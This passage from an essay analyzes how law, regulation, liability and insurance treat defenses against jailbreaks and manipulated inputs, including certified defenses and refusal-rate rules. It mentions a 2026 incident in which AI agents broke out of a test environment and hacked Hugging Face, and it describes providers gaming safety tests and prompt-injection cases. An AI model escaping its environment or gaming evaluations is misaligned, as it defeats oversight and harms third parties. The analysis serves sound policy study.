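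Most large providers rely on a voluntary code, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, to show that they comply. Its safety chapter, drafted for the Commission by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), mentions something close to a provable defense. Measure 5.1 requires safeguards that are "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", including jailbreaks, and lists eight examples. One is "techniques that provide high-assurance quantitative safety guarantees concerning the model's behaviour", but another is ordinary filtering of inputs and outputs, so a provider can choose filtering instead.

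The Code's repeated requirement of the "state of the art" does not make certificates compulsory, even though the Code defines the term as the forefront of research and technology. It requires at least state-of-the-art methods for testing how well safeguards work, but the safeguards themselves need only be "appropriate". The definition of that word allows best practice, meaning what providers of such models already accept, and this does not include certificates as long as no large provider uses them.

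The provider also sets its own standard for acceptable risk, but it must justify that standard and add a safety margin in case someone gets around its safeguards. A certificate could in theory be worth money here, because it could help the provider justify a smaller margin. But a certificate that covers a few replaced words would hardly reduce the margin for a chatbot, since most successful attacks on Anthropic's public demo rewrote the whole request.

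The Code requires providers to disclose more to the authorities than to the public. Before release, a provider must normally send the EU's AI Office a report with its test results and a description of every safety measure and its limitations. It must publish a summary only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and it may remove commercially sensitive details. The Code encourages precise safeguards that preserve useful abilities, for example in medicine, but none of its measures requires a provider to report how many harmless requests it refuses.

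The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among its signatories, while xAI signed only the safety chapter. *Article 55* requires a provider that does not sign to demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance". Signing does not give a provider the legal presumption of conformity that comes with following a harmonised standard, and the European Parliament notes that by October 2026 the Commission had not requested any such standards for general-purpose models. The Commission is nevertheless using its powers, and *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported in November 2026 that the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

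### Disclosure in the United States, test scores in China

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is mainly a disclosure law. Developers that build the largest models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They must also publish a report with each new model and tell the state about serious safety incidents. The law forbids materially false statements about these risks, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A developer with a purely empirical defense would comply if it described that defense honestly and kept to its own framework.

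New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and planned to take effect in January 2027, is similar and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Both laws face federal opposition. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and called for a federal law to override them. An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself. If a court or Congress removed both laws, developers would no longer have a duty to publish, but neither law requires them to prove anything.

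China has come closest to a numerical rule. Its 2023 measures on generative AI led to a technical document in February 2024, which a national standard has since replaced. Under the 2024 document, providers had to watch for malicious inputs. A model had to refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions that it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a sample that it should answer. Each sample needed at least 300 questions.

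It is useful that the Chinese test both required refusals and limited wrong ones, because a model that refused everything would fail. But the test used ordinary questions rather than attacks, and its 5% limit on wrong refusals was loose. Anthropic's system flags 0.05% of its traffic, although the two figures come from very different mixes of requests.

### Technical guidance on proofs

Two technical documents do deal with provable methods. ISO/IEC 24029-2, an international standard from 2023, explains how to choose and apply formal methods to prove that a neural network is robust, for example that its output stays the same for every input within a given range. It doesn't set a radius that a product must reach. In February, ISO/IEC (2026) released a draft of a further part, which covers statistical methods. Smoothing probably fits better under that part, because its certificates rely on random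 samples.

The American standards agency NIST published a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning in 2025. It lists adversarial training, smoothing and formal verification as the three main kinds of defense that have held up against manipulated inputs. NIST also warns that all three trade accuracy for robustness and need extra computation, and that formal verification is hard to apply to large networks.

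Neither document is binding by itself, and no AI regulator appears to require either for approval. The EU's draft cybersecurity standard has no normative references, so a provider can follow it without following any other standard. Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, lists the 24029 series among the published international standards but not among the major European ones for the AI Act.

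### How aviation treats proofs

Regulators can use proofs without requiring them, as they do in aviation. Authorities expect a failure that could destroy an airliner to happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. Testing alone cannot establish that rate, because a manufacturer would need about three billion hours without a failure to show it with 95% confidence. One aircraft would have to fly nonstop for some 340,000 years to log that many hours.

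For software, authorities therefore look at how the manufacturer built and checked it. Under the industry standard DO-178C, the manufacturer of flight-critical software writes precise requirements, traces each one to the code, tests the code thoroughly and has independent people check much of the work. A supplement, DO-333, allows formal proofs to replace some of the tests. Airbus has used proofs in this way. The manufacturer pays for the evidence, so it has a commercial reason to use a proof where one would save testing.

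An AI regulator could copy this arrangement by accepting a certificate in place of part of the required attack testing. This would work only where the requirement is precise. "The flap must not extend above this speed" can be used in a proof as written, but nobody has a comparably precise definition of a harmful request. Flight software also mostly has to withstand faults and bad weather, whereas an AI defense has to withstand attackers who look for gaps between the proof and the real world.

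### Mandating a certificate

A law could require every covered system to have a certificate. The company running the defense, whether provider or deployer, would pay for the extra computing, and users would have some legitimate requests refused.

Such a rule is easy to satisfy without improving safety. A provider could run erase-and-check with an erase length of one. This method erases tokens from a prompt and checks what remains for a harmful request. An erase length of one takes two filter checks per request, so a filter that uses 1% of the main model's computing would add 2%. The provider could then advertise a provable defense, although the guarantee would cover only one token added at the end of a prompt, not two added tokens or a reworded request. A filter that flagged everything would have an unlimited radius. A provider could also calculate its certificates with thousands of copies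 but use only ten to serve customers.

The best reply is that a law requiring a certificate can also specify the threat model, a minimum radius, a minimum certified accuracy on test inputs that the regulator keeps secret, and a maximum rate of wrong refusals. It can require testing with the settings that customers get. Checking compliance would be cheap, since certifying 500 prompts costs about $50 in computing at the prices assumed earlier.

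A chatbot, though, may be unable to meet these conditions together, because changing one word can turn a harmless question into a harmful one. A strict mandate would force the provider to refuse many harmless questions or leave the market.

The mandate makes more sense where an attacker can change only part of the input. For a system that advises the public on benefits or medicines, for example, a legislator could limit the share of test cases in which any single retrieved document can change the answer. RobustRAG, which reads each document separately, met such a condition on most multiple-choice questions, with almost no loss of accuracy when no document was manipulated.

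The penalty would also have to be as large as the cost of the defense. Under the assumptions used earlier for Anthropic, a vote among ten copies through a small filter costs about 3% of revenue, and a vote among 100 costs about 27%. A maximum fine of 3% of turnover, as in the AI Act, would about equal the cost of the weaker version but fall far short of that of the stronger one. A provider that considered only money might prefer to pay the fine, unless the regulator could also take the model off the market, as the Commission can under the Act.

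### Capping the tested failure rate

A legislator could instead set a maximum attack success rate in an official test and let providers choose how to meet it. Providers would pay for testing and retraining, which are mostly one-time costs for each model, and for any filters they need. Anthropic's current filters add about 1% to its computing, so this rule could cost far less than a certificate.

A system could pass the test and still be vulnerable to attack. For a test in which no attack succeeds, the table gives the highest success rate that is plausible at 95% confidence, and the chance that an attacker would succeed at least once in 100 independent attempts at that rate.

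| Attacks tested, none successful | Highest plausible success rate | Chance of at least one success in 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1% |

Even these figures hold only for attacks like those in the test. A provider can train its model on the official attacks, which would raise its score without making the model safer against new ones. New attacks can defeat even a recent flagship model, as OpenAI's biology tests of GPT-5.6 Sol showed.

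A provider can also repeat the test until its system passes. Suppose the law allows 5% of 300 attacks to succeed. A system against which 7% of attacks succeed in the long run has about a 10% chance of passing any one test. If the provider runs ten tests with fresh samples and submits the best result, the chance rises to about two-thirds. If the law doesn't limit wrong refusals, the simplest way to pass is to make the system refuse more requests.

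Each of these tricks has a remedy. Independent testers can keep their attacks secret and replace them regularly. The law can require the provider to report every attempt, and regulators can set a second limit on wrong refusals, as China did. The EU's Code already requires outside evaluators in most cases.

No test covers unknown attacks, but certificates have a similar gap, because they do not cover attacks outside the threat model. A good test can include role-play, coded messages and rewording, which people actually use against chatbots. A certificate that covers only the replacement of a few words leaves these out. So a tested limit would probably protect the public better than a mandatory certificate, at least for chatbots.

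### Publishing both scores

The mildest rule would require providers to publish a safety score, such as the attack success rate, and a score on benign inputs, such as the rate of wrong refusals and the loss in answer quality. Providers would pay for the tests, and users would pay little, since nobody would have to install a new defense.

OpenAI's report on GPT-6 Astra shows that developers can publish figures for both correct and wrong refusals. It gives SecureBio's figures for biology, so readers can see how the stricter safeguards affected each.

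A provider could comply by publishing a bad score and changing nothing. It could also choose easy tests, such as old attacks for the safety score and questions about supply and demand for the benign one, or measure safety at a strong setting and quality at a mild one. Or it could test only a few harmless requests, which it can easily get through without a wrong refusal, and report a wrong-refusal rate of 0%.

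The law can prevent most of this by specifying the test method. Both scores should come from the same model with the same settings, the harmless requests should include some that look harmful, and each score should have a margin of error. A provider could still publish a bad score and do nothing about it, but regulators, business customers comparing products, and courts deciding whether a provider was careless can act on it.

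Attackers can find out which model is easiest to attack by trying several, and an overall failure rate doesn't reveal which attacks worked. Some providers may still object that publishing the rate would help attackers choose which model to try first. Providers could have a short period to fix a serious weakness before they publish.

The same form could include a line for certified accuracy, along with the threat model and radius. A provider without a provable defense would write "none", which would cost nothing. A provider that had paid for a certificate covering only one added token would have to print that limit next to its claim.

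## How liability and insurance change the calculation

Courts can make a provider pay for harm that its safeguards fail to prevent, which gives it a financial reason to improve them even where no regulation requires it. But under the main legal tests, courts weigh the cost of a safeguard against the harm it prevents, and a provable defense is hard to justify once a cheap filter has removed most of the harm. In the 2025 and 2026 cases described below, no court has held an AI provider liable for harm from a manipulated input. Insurers that examine an AI system before covering it appear to rely on tests and audits rather than proofs.

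### When leaving out a precaution is negligent

Under US law, a company is negligent if it fails to take reasonable care and someone suffers harm as a result. Judge Learned Hand expressed the test as a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor with nobody aboard. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L,

where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of an accident without it, and L is the size of the loss. P × L is the expected harm. If a precaution only reduces the harm, as a filter does, its burden must be smaller than the reduction. Judges and juries seldom put numbers into the formula, but it shows what the two sides will argue about.

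A provider cannot escape liability just by showing that no competitor runs a provable defense. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand's court held the owners of two tugboats liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios and missed the weather warnings, even though few tug owners supplied radios at the time. But a radio was cheap and did not make a tug worse at towing, whereas smoothing can be expensive and can make a chatbot less useful.

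### A provable defense as an alternative design

People injured by a product can also sue over a defective design. Under the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential 1998 summary of US law, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable risk and leaving it out made the product unreasonably dangerous. Some states, including California, also let plaintiffs argue that a product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. The parents of a teenager who died by suicide make this argument in *Raine v. OpenAI*, their suit against the maker of ChatGPT, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026).

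Other plaintiffs suing OpenAI say that safer designs were feasible. According to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025), the alternatives in their complaints include ending conversations about self-harm and "effective guardrails deployed elsewhere". A plaintiff who can point to a working filter at a rival company has a much easier case than one who relies on a research paper.

A published provable defense could still qualify as a reasonable alternative design, since the design does not have to be on sale. The plaintiff would need to show that it was practical and would have prevented the injury. Any loss of performance on harmless inputs would count against it. SmoothLLM roughly halved some models' scores for following instructions, and a court would be unlikely to consider such a chatbot a reasonable version of the same product. Smoothing only a guard filter avoids most of that loss, but a majority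 vote can seldom certify that a short harmful request will be refused.

A certificate can be unusually good evidence that the design would have prevented the injury. If the attacker replaced two words, and the smoothed filter would have flagged the plain request with a radius of three, the plaintiff can show that the filter would almost certainly have caught the attack. With an empirical filter, experts would have to test the attack and argue about the result. But if the attacker rewrote the whole request, the certificate does not help the plaintiff.

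RobustRAG, which reads each retrieved document separately, looks like the best candidate. On multiple-choice questions, it lost about one point of accuracy without an attack. Suppose a pharmacy's chatbot gives a dangerous answer because a stranger tampered with one of the ten web pages it consulted. The patient's lawyer could point to RobustRAG as a published design that limits the influence of any single page and, in tests, took at most 3.65 times as long to run. The pharmacy could reply that the method does worse on longer answers and on questions that combine facts from several pages.

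### A worked example with two filters

Suppose a provider spends $1 billion a year on computing, and misuse of its model would cause an average of $200 million of harm a year without a filter. An empirical filter adds 1% to the computing bill and cuts the expected harm to $20 million. Replacing it with a smoothed filter costs another $1 billion and cuts the harm to $15 million.

| Step | Added cost per year | Harm prevented per year | Harm prevented per dollar |
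|---|---|---|---|
| Add the empirical filter | $10 million | $180 million | $18 |
| Upgrade to the smoothed filter | $1 billion | $5 million | half a cent |

Under Hand's formula, a provider would be negligent for leaving out the first filter but not the second, smoothed one. A plaintiff might prefer to compare the smoothed filter with no filter at all, because it would then be credited with preventing $185 million of harm. The smoothed filter would still fail Hand's test, and the provider could answer that the first filter offers most of that benefit for $10 million.

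The upgrade would pass a cost-benefit test if it cost less than the $5 million of harm it would prevent, or 0.5% of the computing bill. The $1 billion is the cost of running 100 full-length copies of each request through a filter that uses 1% as much computing as the main model. If each copy kept only a tenth of the words, the cost would fall to about $100 million, still 20 times the benefit. Ten such copies would cost $10 million, but they would reliably withstand at most one replaced word, so they probably would not prevent the full $5 million of harm.

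The upgrade would also be worth its price if enough harm remained to prevent. At the original price, a smoothed filter that removes a quarter of the remaining harm is worth buying only if that harm exceeds $4 billion a year, 200 times the figure in the example. Even if the filter removed all of it, the remaining harm would have to exceed $1 billion a year.

Wrong refusals are also a cost. If the provider receives 10 billion requests a year and the smoothed filter wrongly refuses an extra 0.5% of them, users face 50 million more refusals. If each one cost users only 10 cents, the total would cancel the $5 million benefit even if the computing were free.

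Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm its product causes even if it was careful. The provider would still choose the empirical filter, because paying $20 million for the remaining harm is far cheaper than paying $1 billion to reduce it. However, strict liability would shift that $20 million loss from the victims to the provider. Under a negligence rule, the victims bear the loss because a provider with the empirical filter has taken reasonable care.

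### The EU's revised rules on defective products

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), comes close to strict liability. A manufacturer must compensate people for damage from a defective product whether or not it was careless. The directive counts software as a product and treats anyone who develops a product, or sells it under their own name, as its manufacturer. A deployer that puts its own brand on a chatbot can therefore be liable alongside the company that supplied the model.

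The directive covers death, injury and medically recognized psychological harm. It also covers damage to property, unless the victim uses the property only for work, and the destruction or corruption of data that the victim does not use for work at all. It does not cover other financial losses. Someone who loses their savings to a scam written with a jailbroken model could not claim under it, and neither could a business whose agent paid a false invoice.

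A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The court must consider cybersecurity requirements and reasonably foreseeable use, which surely includes some attempts to manipulate a chatbot. If a product's purpose is to prevent damage, the court must also consider any failure to prevent it, which could matter to a company that sells guard filters separately. But a product is not defective merely because a better one exists, so a plaintiff could not win just by showing that a rival had a certificate.

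A claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to make the company disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. For a jailbreak, this could include attack tests, known weaknesses and any internal comparison with a provable defense. If the company withholds the evidence, the court presumes that the product is defective. The court must also presume a defect, its causal link to the damage, or both, if technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows they are likely. The company can rebut these presumptions, and a certificate that covered the attack would help it do so.

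The state-of-the-art defense protects a company from liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available before the product left its control. Showing that it could not afford a fix is not enough. OpenAI acknowledges that some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model of this kind, so a provider would struggle to argue that its model's vulnerability was undiscoverable. It might have a better argument if the attack were of an entirely new type. Countries may keep existing rules that remove this defense, and may add new ones for particular kinds of product.

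An attacker's involvement does not reduce what the company owes to an injured third party. But if the injured person was at fault, for instance by deliberately defeating the safeguards, the court may reduce the compensation or refuse it.

The new rules apply to products that reach the market from December 9, 2026. Products on sale before then stay under the 1985 directive. EU countries have until the same day to write the rules into national law, and it is unclear whether all will be ready. If a country is late, an injured person generally cannot sue a company under the directive alone, but national courts must interpret existing law in line with it as far as they can.

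The European Commission also proposed a separate AI Liability Directive, which would have made fault-based claims easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) and Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, discuss the resulting gaps, including the difficulty of assigning responsibility among the companies behind an AI system. In October 2026, the Parliament's centrist parties were split over whether to bring such rules back (Stanciuc, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, 2026).

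### What American courts have decided

The most relevant ruling concerns Character.AI, an app that lets users talk to invented characters. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the mother of a 14-year-old who died by suicide sued the app's maker and Google. On May 21, 2025, a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss most of her claims, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025). At that stage a judge assumes the alleged facts are true, so the ruling did not establish that the app was defective.

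Berbari and Laws explain that the judge allowed claims about the app's design but not about what its characters said. The design claims were partly that the app failed to confirm users' ages and gave them no way to exclude indecent content. A claim about a missing or weak guard filter seems to fit that category, although a provider could reply that it is really about the words the filter let through.

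No jury or appeals court reviewed that reasoning. Character.AI and Google settled in January 2026 without admitting wrongdoing, according to OpenClassActions' *Character.AI & Google Settle Teen Chatbot Harm Lawsuits*. The settlement sets no precedent on how good a safeguard must be.

Two rulings in cases against OpenAI are procedural. In February 2026, a California judge coordinated a group of suits as *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) so that one court can handle them together. The group had about two dozen suits by July, and lawyers expected 50 or more, Swift reported in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026). A federal judge also declined to dismiss or pause a wrongful-death suit, but he was deciding whether it overlapped too much with the state cases, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot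 role won't be halted*.

OpenAI asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss three suits over a 2025 mass shooting, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. It argued that ChatGPT is not a product and that a chatbot is not liable when criminals use factual information. A win on either point would weaken many claims based on missing safeguards.

Juries are willing to judge software design. In March 2026, a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing addictive features that harmed young users, according to SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*. Compensation for financial harm is harder to win. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* cites a gambling case in which a federal court held that New York product liability law requires a physical injury.

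Several pending suits directly challenge AI companies' safeguards. A class action filed in January 2026 alleges that xAI failed to stop its chatbot Grok from producing sexual images of people without their consent, according to Bloomberg Law's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit* (2026). Bernard and Hendrix report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) that eight US states sued OpenAI in October, mainly alleging that it made unfounded claims about safety. Some of the states also allege that its guardrails are easy to circumvent. A provider that advertised a certificate covering three replaced words as a general guarantee of safety would invite the same complaint about unfounded safety claims.

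Other suits followed an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. A public interest law group sued OpenAI in September (Lotz, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, 2026), and California sued in November (Bonk, *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*, 2026). The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) also cites the incident, but it targets five AI companies and seeks a court order instead of damages. The agents acted on their own, so a defense against manipulated inputs would not have prevented the breach.

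### Cases about manipulated inputs

In the two clearest cases about manipulated inputs, the accused party is the alleged manipulator, not the AI provider. *AI Prompt-Injection Hacking Creates Emerging Legal Risks* (Bush and Gray, 2026) describes both. In August 2026, a Connecticut judge found that a man representing himself had hidden instructions to AI systems in his court filings, and barred him from filing electronically. In the other case, which began in June 2025, the medical AI company OpenEvidence accuses its competitor Doximity of using manipulated prompts to extract trade secrets.

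*Raine*, which is still pending, comes closest to testing a provider's responsibility. OpenAI's lawyers argue that ChatGPT directed the teenager to sources of help more than 100 times and that he repeatedly disguised his intentions to get past its warnings, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide*. The company also says he broke its terms of use, which forbid users from bypassing safeguards, Storyboard18 reports. The family blames the model's design and says OpenAI released it despite safety concerns.

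Even if OpenAI's account is right, a certificate that covers only a few replaced words would probably not have helped, because a user who gives a false reason for a question changes the context of the whole conversation. The case could still establish how far a provider must anticipate users who try to get around its safeguards.

Nobody yet knows which legal theory would apply to a provider that failed to test for such attacks. Mondaq's *Prompt Injection Social Engineering Attacks on AI* suggests that it could be negligence, product liability or a law that does not exist yet. Bush and Gray advise businesses to assume that some attacks will succeed, limit what an AI system can access, and have people review important decisions. These precautions are cheap compared with smoothing, so a court applying Hand's formula is more likely to expect them.

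### What insurers will cover

Insurance can reward a good defense even if no case reaches a verdict, because insurers set yearly premiums according to the losses they expect. But many insurers have responded to AI by limiting what they cover. In January 2026, the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies, as scenarica notes in *The Warning Label*. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a much broader exclusion for policies that cover directors and professional services.

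Specialist insurers cover AI systems in return for evidence of how well they perform. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018, and pays if a system does worse than its seller promised. In 2025, the Canadian company Armilla began selling policies, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that pay when an AI system falls far below its tested performance. Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American startup, links insurance to its own standard for AI agents, which includes regular outside testing against jailbreaks and hidden instructions.

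These companies therefore treat tested robustness as a condition of cover or a factor in its price. None of them appears to offer a discount for a certificate, and a discount alone would not pay for one. In the worked example, the smoothed filter reduces expected losses by $5 million. Suppose an insurer charged double the expected loss because it distrusted the empirical filter, and dropped that surcharge for the smoothed one. The premium would fall from $40 million to $15 million, saving $25 million, but the smoothed filter would cost $1 billion.

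A certificate might be worth more to an insurer than those averages suggest. Insurers rely on most customers not having a loss in the same year, but a new jailbreak can work against every business that uses the same model. An executive at the insurance broker Aon said in 2025 that insurers could handle a $400 million loss at one company, but not an AI failure that caused 10,000 losses at once. A certificate rules out such attacks within its radius. For most chatbots that radius is too small to reassure an insurer, but a guarantee that holds when any one of ten retrieved documents is manipulated might be enough.

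### How contracts and prices move the loss

Contracts determine how much of a loss the deployer bears. Business software contracts commonly cap the supplier's liability at about what the customer paid over the previous year. If a shop pays $100,000 a year for a model and a manipulated input causes a $5 million loss, the shop may recover only 2% of the loss from the provider. The shop then has a strong reason to want a better defense, but it cannot retrain the model, though it can restrict what the chatbot reads and does or have it read documents separately.

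A deployer may in turn pass the loss to its own customers. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), JPMorgan leaves its clients to bear losses from an AI agent. ActuIA adds that the EU directive would not help these clients because it does not cover lost money. If someone is injured, though, no contract can limit their compensation under the directive. They can claim the full amount from any liable company, and the liable companies then divide the cost among themselves.

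Certificates could make security promises in contracts easier to enforce. A provider could promise a certain certified accuracy at a stated radius, and either side could check it with an agreed set of test inputs. A promise of "reasonable security" is much easier to dispute. But a provider would probably charge a high price for a promise of certified accuracy, or limit it to a few narrow uses.

Users eventually pay part of the cost through prices. If the provider in the example has 50 million paying users, the empirical filter costs 20 cents per user a year and the smoothed upgrade costs $20. The upgrade prevents an extra 10 cents of harm per user. How much of the $20 users pay depends on competition. If every provider faces the same cost, they will probably pass most of it on to users. A provider that adopts the defense alone has to absorb more of the cost or lose customers.

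### Liability as the main incentive

The economist Steven Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the standard comparison of the two approaches, argues that liability works well when companies know more about their risks than a regulator does, because they can choose the cheapest effective precaution. That describes AI providers fairly well. Anthropic cut its filters' share of its computing bill from about 24% to about 1%, and a law that required a particular defense might have discouraged the search for a cheaper one. Several US senators want civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced AI because they think it would strengthen the incentive to prevent harm, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*.

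Shavell also identified two situations in which liability works badly, and both apply here. The first is when victims are unlikely to sue successfully. Someone who falls for a fraudulent email usually cannot tell whether a model wrote it, let alone which model. If victims trace and win only one case in ten, a provider that causes $20 million of harm pays about $2 million, so it has too little financial reason to prevent the harm.

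Liability gives a company too little incentive to buy a defense when the harm could exceed what the company can pay. Suppose there is a one-in-1,000 chance each year that a jailbroken model contributes to a $1 trillion disaster. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, but a provider worth $100 billion can lose only that much, so its own expected loss is $100 million a year. A defense that removed the risk for $500 million a year would therefore be worth the money to society but not to the provider. Compulsory insurance would narrow this gap only up to the amount insurers are willing to cover.

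In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil proposes a way around this limit. Courts would award punitive damages, which go beyond compensation, when an AI system causes a smaller harm that could easily have been a catastrophe too large to insure. The company would then pay for the risk it took while it still had the money. But the US Supreme Court held in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation. A near miss that caused $10 million of harm would normally support less than $100 million in punitive damages, far below the example's $1 billion of expected harm in a single year.

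Liability can also push a provider toward refusing too much. An injured person can sue over a harmful answer, but a nurse who gets no answer to a harmless question about overdoses has no realistic claim. The provider therefore bears the full legal cost of a harmful answer but only the commercial cost of a wrong refusal. A court could correct some of this imbalance by counting wrong refusals as part of the burden in Hand's formula, but only in the few cases that reach a judgment.
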